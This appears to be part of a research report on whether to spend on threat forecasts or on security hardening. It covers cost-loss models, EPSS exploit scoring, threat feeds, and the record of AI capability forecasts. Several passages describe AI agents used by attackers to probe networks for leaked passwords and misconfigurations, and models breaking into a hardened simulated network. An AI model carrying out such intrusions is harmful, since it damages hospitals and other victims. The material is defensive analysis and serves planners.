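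| Cost of protecting for a month | Cost-loss ratio | Best policy without a forecast | Monthly expense without a forecast | Monthly expense following the alarms | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.02 | Always protect | £20,000 | £44,800 | None |
| £100,000 | 0.1 | Always protect | £100,000 | £64,000 | 45% |
| £200,000 | 0.2 | Either | £200,000 | £88,000 | 70% |
| £400,000 | 0.4 | Never protect | £200,000 | £136,000 | 53% |
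| £800,000 | 0.8 | Never protect | £200,000 | £232,000 | None |

Across the rows, the same service saves between nothing and 70% of what perfect warnings would save. Its value peaks when the cost-loss ratio (C/L) equals the base rate (o). Substituting o for C/L then reduces the formula to H − F, here 0.8 − 0.1. At that point always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the user has no good policy without forecasts. When protection is very cheap, the user should always protect, because the few attacks the service misses would cost more than all the unnecessary protection. When protection is very expensive, acting on the warnings costs too much because some are false alarms.

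Real forecasts behave the same way. Richardson looked at the five-day rain forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast from a single yes-or-no forecast. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it.

Probability forecasts help more people than yes-or-no forecasts because each user can act at their own threshold. The European weather centre ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with rain gives a probability. Zhu and colleagues (2001) found that a much wider range of users can benefit from such a set of forecasts than from a single forecast. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, estimated that the gain was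 equivalent to many years' development of the forecasting system. A national agency that warns thousands of organisations about AI threats has users with very different costs. If it publishes only "likely" or "unlikely", it in effect chooses one threshold for all of them.

### Cheap measures and rare threats

A planner should therefore buy the cheap measures whatever the forecast and use forecasts to decide on the expensive ones. Installing updates and testing backups cost much less than a break-in, and break-ins are common. Disconnecting a hospital or vaccinating a whole population is expensive enough for a good forecast to matter.

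But a measure is cheap here only if it costs little compared with the base rate times the loss. A measure that costs 2% of the loss is clearly worth buying if the event happens one year in five, but not if it happens one year in a thousand. An engineered pandemic would cause an enormous loss, but its yearly probability may be very small. Even when a measure costs only a small fraction of that loss, the fraction can be close to the base rate, which is where forecasts help most.

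In Richardson's figures for heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, nearly all of the forecast's value went to users with low cost-loss ratios. Those who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. Yet the forecast's Brier skill score was only 0.06 out of 1. Murphy showed in 1966 that this score equals the average value over users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios, so a forecast of a rare event can score close to zero and still be very useful to users with low ratios.

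Such users need forecasts that can tell small probabilities apart. If ECMWF runs its model 50 times, the smallest probability above zero it can report directly is 2%, which doesn't help someone who would act at half a per cent. Richardson's idealised calculations showed gains from several hundred runs when the event was rare and protection was cheap. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* likewise reports significant gains from more runs at low cost-loss ratios, which it links to large losses. A panel of experts on AI-enabled bioterrorism has a harder problem, because it must distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance with no history of such events to check its forecasts against.

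CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that users who choose their thresholds from a forecast's past performance may get less value than expected if conditions change or the past sample was too small. This warning applies even more to AI, because atmospheric physics at least stays the same from one winter to the next. The model also assumes that protection works completely and that the user cares only about the average expense over many occasions. A road-gritting department can reasonably focus on the average, but a health ministry facing one possible catastrophe may not get enough occasions for the average to mean much.

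### How much hardening is enough?

In the cost-loss model, the user either protects completely or does nothing. Most security budgets can be larger or smaller, and each extra dollar usually buys less safety than the one before. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The firm's expected loss without extra security is the loss from a break-in, times the probability that someone attempts one, times the *vulnerability*, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Spending reduces the vulnerability at a diminishing rate, and the firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

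Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $400,000, and that spending $100,000 on hardening halves the loss while spending $200,000 cuts it to a third. This is one of the patterns that Gordon and Loeb consider. The firm's total cost, including the remaining loss, is $300,000 with the smaller budget and about $333,000 with the larger one, so the extra spending is wasteful. The best budget in this case is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of such patterns, the best budget is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss.

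They also show that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend. In one of the two families, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information instead. With the parameters in their example, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. So a forecast that only identifies the weakest system is not enough to decide where to spend, because the planner also needs to know how much protection the money would buy there.

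The model can also be used to estimate what a forecast of how likely an attack is would be worth. Suppose the firm's expected loss is either $200,000 or $600,000, with equal probability, depending on how much attackers want its data. If it plans for the average, it spends $100,000 and bears a total cost of $300,000. If it knew which case was true, it would spend about $41,000 or $145,000, and its total cost would average about $286,000. Perfect information is worth less than $14,000 to this firm, under 5% of its total cost, because spending somewhat too much or too little adds little to that total. In the two-threat example, perfect information cut the loss by three quarters. A forecast that shows which defence to buy can be worth far more than one that only adjusts the size of the budget.

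Maryland Smith Research (2026) presents 37% of expected loss as a general benchmark for executives, and suggests updating the model's inputs as new information emerges. But Gordon and Loeb's original conditions are stricter. They assume that a firm can buy security in any amount, with no fixed cost, and they leave open whether the limit holds for every plausible way that spending could reduce risk. The limit can easily fail when a defence works only if it is complete. If £90 million buys a vaccine factory that prevents an expected loss of £100 million, and half a factory prevents nothing, the right budget is 90% of the loss.

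Gordon and Loeb restrict their model to finite losses below some very large number. They exclude national and public assets, and anything else whose loss might be a catastrophe. They assume a firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which they consider unrealistic for immense losses. A more cautious firm would spend more. The 37% limit is therefore a sensible check on a hospital group's ordinary cyber budget, but a government should not use it to cap spending against an engineered pandemic.

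### Waiting for the attacker to show the weak point

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm faces one threat and makes one decision. Böhme and Moore (2010) summarise their 2009 model, *The Iterated Weakest Link*, in which a defender faces many threats, each with its own defence, and can invest again after each attack. The attacker knows what every attack would cost and uses the cheapest one still open, but only if it is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of these costs, so it may not know which weak point will be attacked next.

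Böhme and Moore's example has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows the attack costs exactly buys 11 defences and suffers no attacks, presumably because the cheapest remaining attack would cost the attacker more than it brings in. The next table shows what happens as the defender becomes less certain.

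| Uncertainty about attack costs (model's scale) | Defences bought with only one chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start with later chances to invest | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with only one chance to invest buys an extra defence as insurance if it is slightly uncertain, and gives up defending if it is very uncertain. A defender that can invest again later buys fewer defences at first, waits for an attack to reveal the weakest point, and then fixes that. Böhme and Moore conclude that some break-ins may result from a sensible strategy rather than negligence. Knowing more in advance is still valuable, because the return on security spending falls from 51.5% with no uncertainty to 18.9% at the highest level, even when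 the defender can learn from attacks.

British card fraud is a real example. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, as the banks expected. But fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began to add PIN checks for online payments.

Waiting for an attack to show which weak point to fix works only if the defender can afford the first attack. Suppose an organisation has ten weak points, each costing £10,000 to fix, and attackers will use only one of them. Fixing all ten costs £100,000. Waiting costs one attack plus £10,000, so it is cheaper if the attack costs less than £90,000. If the attackers then move to a second weak point, waiting is cheaper only if each attack costs less than £40,000. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack takes 2.5% of the asset's value, and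 their model doesn't include losses that the defender can't survive. They also count only the defender's own costs, and note that public policy may have to make up for the harm to others. If a hospital waits for an attack to reveal its weakest server, its patients can't get back the treatment they miss.

Defenders can learn about their weak points more cheaply than this by hiring testers to break into their systems. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) adds this option to the investment decision. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to security work that developers do before they release software. In its model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and also raises the attacker's costs, so the same money buys both information and hardening.

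### Conditions that favour each side

A better forecast is likely to be the better purchase when:

- a tailored defence is much stronger than the broad one, and the planner has time to buy it after the forecast arrives;
- the planner is close to indifferent between two choices, or the cost of protecting is close to the base rate times the loss;
- the planner has already bought the cheap measures, and more hardening would achieve little or would need aiming at particular systems;
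- the forecast shows *which* defence to buy, and a long enough record of comparable forecasts supports its accuracy.

The same money is likely to do more as hardening when:

- the measure is cheap compared with the base rate times the loss;
- it would cut the loss so far, whichever threat came, that no realistic forecast could justify switching to a tailored defence;
- the list of threats is probably incomplete, or attackers can see a tailored defence and go round it;
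- one wrong forecast, or one attack allowed through in order to learn from it, could cause a loss that nobody can repair.

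## What has been measured about threat intelligence in cyber security?

A forecast of the target helped the hospital group because its repair team could work on only one system before the attack. Security staff also have to choose what to fix every month, on a much larger scale. In 2022, 25,068 new flaws went onto the public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each known software flaw a number. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was 24% more than the year before. It cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%.

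Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors around the world recorded attempts to exploit only 6.4% of the flaws on the list (12,243 of 192,035). A good forecast of which flaws attackers will try could therefore save most of the work of fixing flaws. Such forecasts are also unusually easy to check, because every flaw has an identifying number and sensors record which ones attackers try over the next month.

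### How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works

Many organisations decide which security flaws to fix first by severity. A common rule is to fix every flaw rated 7 or above on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. But the score most people use does not change when circumstances do, for example when somebody publishes working attack code. Attackers may also have no interest in a very severe flaw.

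Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit each published security flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, hosts the group behind EPSS.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, released in 2023. Four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines supplied 6.4 million observations of past attacks, each recording a flaw and a day on which somebody tried to exploit it. For every flaw, the team collected 1,477 facts, including the maker of the software, the age of the flaw, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether attack code was public. A machine-learning program then built a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Published attack code contributed more to the scores than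 any other group of facts.

The team trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, scored all the flaws as they stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with attacks in the following 30 days. Testing against later attacks meant the model could not do well just by memorising past data.

The forecasts cover 30 days because of feedback from users. The first version predicted attacks over the year after publication, but security staff objected that they mostly decide what to include in the next round of updates. A year-ahead forecast might have been just as accurate but changed fewer of their decisions.

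### Coverage, efficiency and effort

The developers use three measures to compare rules for choosing what to fix:

- *Effort* is the share of all published flaws that the rule selects.
- *Efficiency* is the share of the selected flaws that attackers then try to exploit.
- *Coverage* is the share of the flaws attackers try to exploit that the rule had selected.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers will use 50. A rule that selects 100 flaws, including 40 of those 50, has an effort of 10%, an efficiency of 40% and a coverage of 80%. Selecting all 1,000 gives 100% coverage but only 5% efficiency. The next table gives results from the December 2022 test.

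| Rule for what to fix | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws an attacker can use without an account | 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Flaws that let an attacker run their own code | 17% | 11.4% | 48% |
| Severity of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores, for the same effort | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

For the same number of fixes, prioritizing by EPSS instead of the severity score covered nearly three times as many of the flaws that attackers used. Fixing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more covers 82% of the flaws that attackers used, but it means fixing about 110,000 flaws. Prioritizing by EPSS reached the same coverage with fewer than 14,000, about an eighth as many.

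Later versions show a similar advantage. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the system, reports that the severity rule covers 75% of attacked flaws with an effort of 50.7% and an efficiency of about 6%. The fourth version reaches the same coverage with an effort of 6% and an efficiency of 47%. The company also says the third version had become slightly less accurate over two years, so even a successful forecasting system needs continued spending.

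The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 and the fourth version 0.514 on the same data, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The announcement doesn't give the new version's coverage, efficiency or effort, so a security manager can't tell from it how many fixes the improvement would save.

### How far to trust the scores

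EPSS scores are useful as probabilities only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that attackers use about 10% of the flaws with a score of 0.1. Jacobs and colleagues found a close match between scores and outcomes. They also report a Brier score of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect, and call it "objectively very low". It is low partly because attacks are rare. Attackers used about 4% of the flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a probability of 4% would score about 0.04. EPSS removes roughly 60% of that error, compared with 6% for the heavy-rain forecasts in Richardson's figures.

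Users can combine calibrated probabilities to calculate the risk to a whole machine. If a server has 20 flaws, each with an independent 2% chance of attack, the probability that attackers use at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A rule that looks at flaws one at a time would probably leave all 20 for later.

EPSS predicts whether a flaw will be attacked somewhere in the world, but a hospital wants to know whether it will be attacked itself. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, attacks on fewer than 5% of exploited flaws ever reach more than a tenth of organisations. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also omits how much damage an attack would do and what protections the organisation already has.

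The cost-loss model can combine an EPSS score with the information the score leaves out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an urgent fix takes £500 of staff time, a break-in costs £500,000, and an attack that is under way somewhere has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching this hospital and succeeding. The fix is worth its cost if the EPSS score is above 5%. If the server holds patient records and a break-in would cost £5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. If a break-in would cost £500,000 but the machine is cut off from the internet and the chance is 1 in 5,000, no score justifies the urgent fix. The hospital has to supply these figures itself, and they can matter as much as the forecast.

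The evidence for EPSS also comes mainly from the people who build it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that outsiders cannot see the underlying data or the model. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, made a similar complaint and warned that donations of data and labour to EPSS could stop at any time. Commercial rivals are no easier to check. Jacobs and colleagues found that several vendors publish neither their predictions nor their performance.

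The sensors also miss some attacks, because they detect only those they have been programmed to recognise. They mostly monitor the public edge of networks, so they are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. They count every attempt, including failed attempts and those on machines that don't have the flaw. High coverage therefore shows that a rule picked the flaws attackers tried to exploit, but it doesn't show that organisations using the rule suffer fewer break-ins.

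Attackers can also read the scores. Jacobs and colleagues say that criminals might turn to low-scoring flaws if enough defenders ignored them, or plant misleading material on the websites that supply the model's data. In 2023 they knew of no evidence that anyone had done either.

### The list of known exploited flaws

The US cyber security agency CISA keeps a simpler guide, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It lists flaws that attackers have already used, and federal agencies must give these flaws priority under a government directive. At the end of 2022 it had 866 entries.

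In the December 2022 test, fixing everything in the catalogue took an effort of 0.5% and had an efficiency of 53.2%, but it covered only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried that month. Jacobs and colleagues got better results with another simple rule, fixing any flaw that has a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. That rule had an efficiency of 60.5% and a coverage of 14.9%, but required fixing almost twice as many flaws.

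The comparison is a little unfair to CISA's catalogue, because the test gives a failed scan the same weight as a break-in at a ministry. The catalogue records confirmed cases, and a flaw that let one spy into one agency may belong there even if few sensors ever detect it. The catalogue also includes instructions for agencies, an advantage that no accuracy measure captures.

In the year to August 2025, three flaws in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft led to 29 of the incidents that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with, according to CPO Magazine. An organisation running one of those products would have gained a lot from an early warning. But the three flaws account for about 7% of the 429 incidents in which the NCSC gave support that year, a total reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*.

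Both EPSS and the catalogue cover only flaws that somebody has recorded. EPSS has been unable to score undisclosed flaws since its second version, when the developers replaced the spreadsheet with a central model. Any tool that reads the CVE list also misses some public flaws. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 that had a number and a public advisory but no entry on the list.

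### Threat feeds

Security companies also sell information about attackers, and volunteers and public bodies give some away. Much of it comes as *threat feeds*, which are lists of traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A customer can load a feed into a firewall and block everything on it.

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, both public and commercial. They measured each feed's size, speed, accuracy and completeness, and how many of its entries appeared in no other feed. Most entries in one feed were missing from the others, and bigger feeds were not reliably better. The feeds that list addresses scanning the internet caught only a small part of the scanning found in an independent record.

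Paying more doesn't obviously solve the problem. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared datasets from two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%. When the same trace appeared in both vendors' data, one vendor had it about a month later than the other on average. That is a long delay for a trace such as an internet address, which an attacker can easily replace.

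The overlap gives a rough idea of how much the vendors miss. If each vendor saw a random sample of the traces, an overlap of 3% would mean that each saw about 3% of them. Real vendors' samples aren't random, because they have different customers in different places, so each may know its own part of the world fairly well and still overlap little with the other. Either way, a lack of warnings from one feed is not a sign that a customer is safe.

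Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. Poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect, and they seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting the most attacks. Saving time is a real benefit, but it differs from the benefit in the two-threat example, where a forecast is valuable because it leads the planner to buy a different defence. If a feed only helps an analyst reach the same conclusion an hour sooner, its price should be compared with the value of that hour.

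Nobody can calculate a feed's coverage exactly, because no complete list of attackers' traces exists. EPSS has a much clearer record, largely because it starts from a nearly complete list of flaws.

### Attacks by AI agents since September 2026

EPSS and most of the feed research date from a time when a person had to choose each target, or write a program that tried the same trick everywhere. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software such as Artex, which runs a team of AI agents that probe a network for weaknesses and was first used by security testers. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the NCSC says the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. Folha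 de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some of the attacks took services down or broke into systems.

The agents mostly look for default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than flaws with CVE numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC said they were exploiting neither new nor known vulnerabilities, and UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* gives the same account. This is surprising because the NCSC predicted in 2025 that AI would increase attacks on known flaws that organisations had not fixed. EPSS has no score for a default password, so a hospital could follow its ranking perfectly and still let these attackers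 in.

The size of the rise is unclear. Press accounts of the NCSC's post describe incidents in several sectors but give no count. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running this kind of software on 8,105 machines, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. The NCSC's annual figures stop at the end of August, just before the rise. They show 1,831 reports of attacks and 337 that needed its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, 429 needed support. These totals depend on what victims report and which cases the agency takes on, so they are a poor guide to the real number of attacks.

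The same annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on applications open to the internet, phishing, misuse of genuine accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. Planners have little need to pay for forecasts of phishing and stolen accounts, because stronger login checks help whoever the attacker is. But "applications open to the internet" covers thousands of products, so a manager who knows that attackers will come through one of them still has to decide which to update first.

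### Is "which flaw?" still a useful question?

Forecasts of which flaws attackers will use are valuable because attackers use so few. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers will use 50 of them. If it chooses at random, it fixes about 5 of the 50 and leaves 45 open. With a perfect forecast, it fixes all 50. Now suppose AI makes attacks so easy that attackers use 500 of the flaws. Choosing at random leaves about 450 of these open, and a perfect forecast leaves 400. The team still fixes about 50 more of the flaws attackers use, but the organisation is hardly safer, since an intruder needs only one way in. Hiring more staff to fix flaws, or connecting fewer systems to the internet, would help more.

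The published figures do not show a large rise in the share of flaws that attackers use by the spring of 2026. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all flaws in December 2022. In 2025 Empirical Security counted around 12,000 exploited flaws a month, about 5% of those with a severity score, but it had also added new sources of attack data. In its May 2026 test, a random ranking of flaws scored 0.025. On this kind of scale, a random ranking's score normally equals the share of flaws that attackers use, which would put the share at about 2.5%. The changes in the data make a trend hard to read, though a tenfold increase would be hard to miss. None of these figures would include attackers who rely on weak passwords.

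Speed may be a bigger problem for forecasts than volume. Cyentia Institute found that half of the flaws attackers ever use are first attacked within about 139 days of publication. It also found that 38% of current attempts target flaws more than ten years old, which organisations should have fixed without needing a forecast. A company that fixes 15.5% of its open flaws each month, in no particular order, still has 46% of them open after 139 days. If attackers took a week, 96% would still be open, and a ranking would be very valuable as long as it was right within days.

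That is harder than being right within months, because EPSS scores a flaw using what people publish after its disclosure, especially attack code. If AI can turn a security notice into a working attack before anyone posts code or discusses the flaw, the first attack may come before the score rises. The NCSC said in July 2026 that parts of an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and scouting targets, can now take minutes instead of weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. ITPro cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that a group linked to China used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Both reports suggest shorter gaps between publication and first attack, but neither measures them.

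Defenders can't simply match attackers' speed. David Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that they can't use AI agents as freely as attackers do, because an automatic fix may break a system that people depend on. Much of the NCSC's advice on the new attacks therefore concerns steps that organisations can take before anyone identifies a particular flaw, such as finding out which of their systems can be reached from the internet, restricting as many as possible to staff and partners, and hardening the rest. A system that an attacker can't reach is safer on the day a flaw becomes public, when EPSS doesn't yet have data on it.

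## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Anyone with the sensor data can check EPSS against thousands of flaws each month. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are harder to check, because there are few of them and many concern events years away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. A few forecasts have now come due, and some predicted too much progress while others predicted too little.

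### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The participants were 80 subject experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Some questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests within about three years. In 2025 the institute compared the answers with the results. The table shows the average probability each group gave to a result at least as good as the one AI achieved.

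| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts' forecasts would imply about a 0.2% chance of all four results if the results were independent, but the same model improvements raised all four scores. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four, and one surprise can't show that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. Still, a good general forecasting record didn't help on these questions, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every one.

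### Extending a trend

Other forecasters measure a trend and extend it. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

Chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

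Here h is the model's *50% time horizon*, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The number b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when it must succeed more often. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. An attacker who can easily retry may accept 50% or less, while a hospital that uses AI to repair its systems needs far more than 80%.

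The forecast horizon is today's horizon multiplied by 2 to the power m/d, where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. The forecast is very sensitive to d. METR's first data set, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and testing software, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, a horizon grows about 21-fold if it doubles every 165 days and about 48-fold if it doubles every 131. METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

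Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a careful forecast of this kind in January 2026. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

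### Where METR's task set stopped working

The 12-hour figure was unreliable. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The interval was this wide because the test had too few long tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. So by early 2026, when forecasters most needed to know whether progress was speeding up, the best available measure could barely distinguish one leading model from the next.

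On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours), and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the year's progress near the top of Cotra's range, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

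The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively more easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, than on work where nobody can quickly tell success from failure.

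The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a similar measure for hacking tasks. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months, then revised it to 4.7. Over two years, the first figure implies 8-fold growth and the second about 35-fold. Newer models then exceeded both trends. AISI has early access to the models and staff who study them full time, yet it had expected to use its hardest simulated network for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network in 5 hours 18 minutes, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

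### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred the other way, overestimating the pace of progress, at least at first. In it, AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027. A commenter in the same 2025 forum thread noted that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The best model had reached about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, or about half the predicted gain. The scenario's authors graded their 2025 predictions early the next year and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

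By November 2026 observers no longer agreed on whether the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast or too slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones), puts events several months ahead of the scenario. The post relies on METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.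 The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Both findings may be right, because a model can improve quickly while the work people give it remains messy and hard to hand over. The benchmark trends are probably the better guide for a planner worried about hacking. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked, so hacking resembles the checkable tasks on which models have improved most. Mistakes in laboratory work may not show for weeks, so a planner worried about that work has more reason to discount the trends.

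### Three official assessments

The forecasts so far concern AI systems. The NCSC's assessments try to say what attackers will do with them. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked about two years ahead. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks to 2028, in November 2026. All three come from a part of the NCSC that uses the British government's probability yardstick, in which a phrase stands for a range:

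- "unlikely": 25% to 35%
- "realistic possibility": 40% to just under 50%
- "likely": 55% to 75%
- "highly likely": 80% to 90%
- "almost certain": 95% or more

| Published | Prediction | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89, and 80 the year after |
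| January 2024 | More advanced uses are "unlikely" before 2025 | Apparently correct, since the May 2025 assessment still described skilled people directing advanced attacks |
| May 2025 | AI will "almost certainly" shorten the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it, already down to days | In December 2026 the NCSC advised fixing flaws within hours |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" to 2027 | Models have broken into a hardened simulated network unaided, and no public case shows criminals doing the same to a real one |
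| May 2025 | "Technical surprise is likely" | Correct |
| November 2026 | AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Open |
| November 2026 | Russia and China are "highly likely" to use AI more routinely by 2028 | Open |

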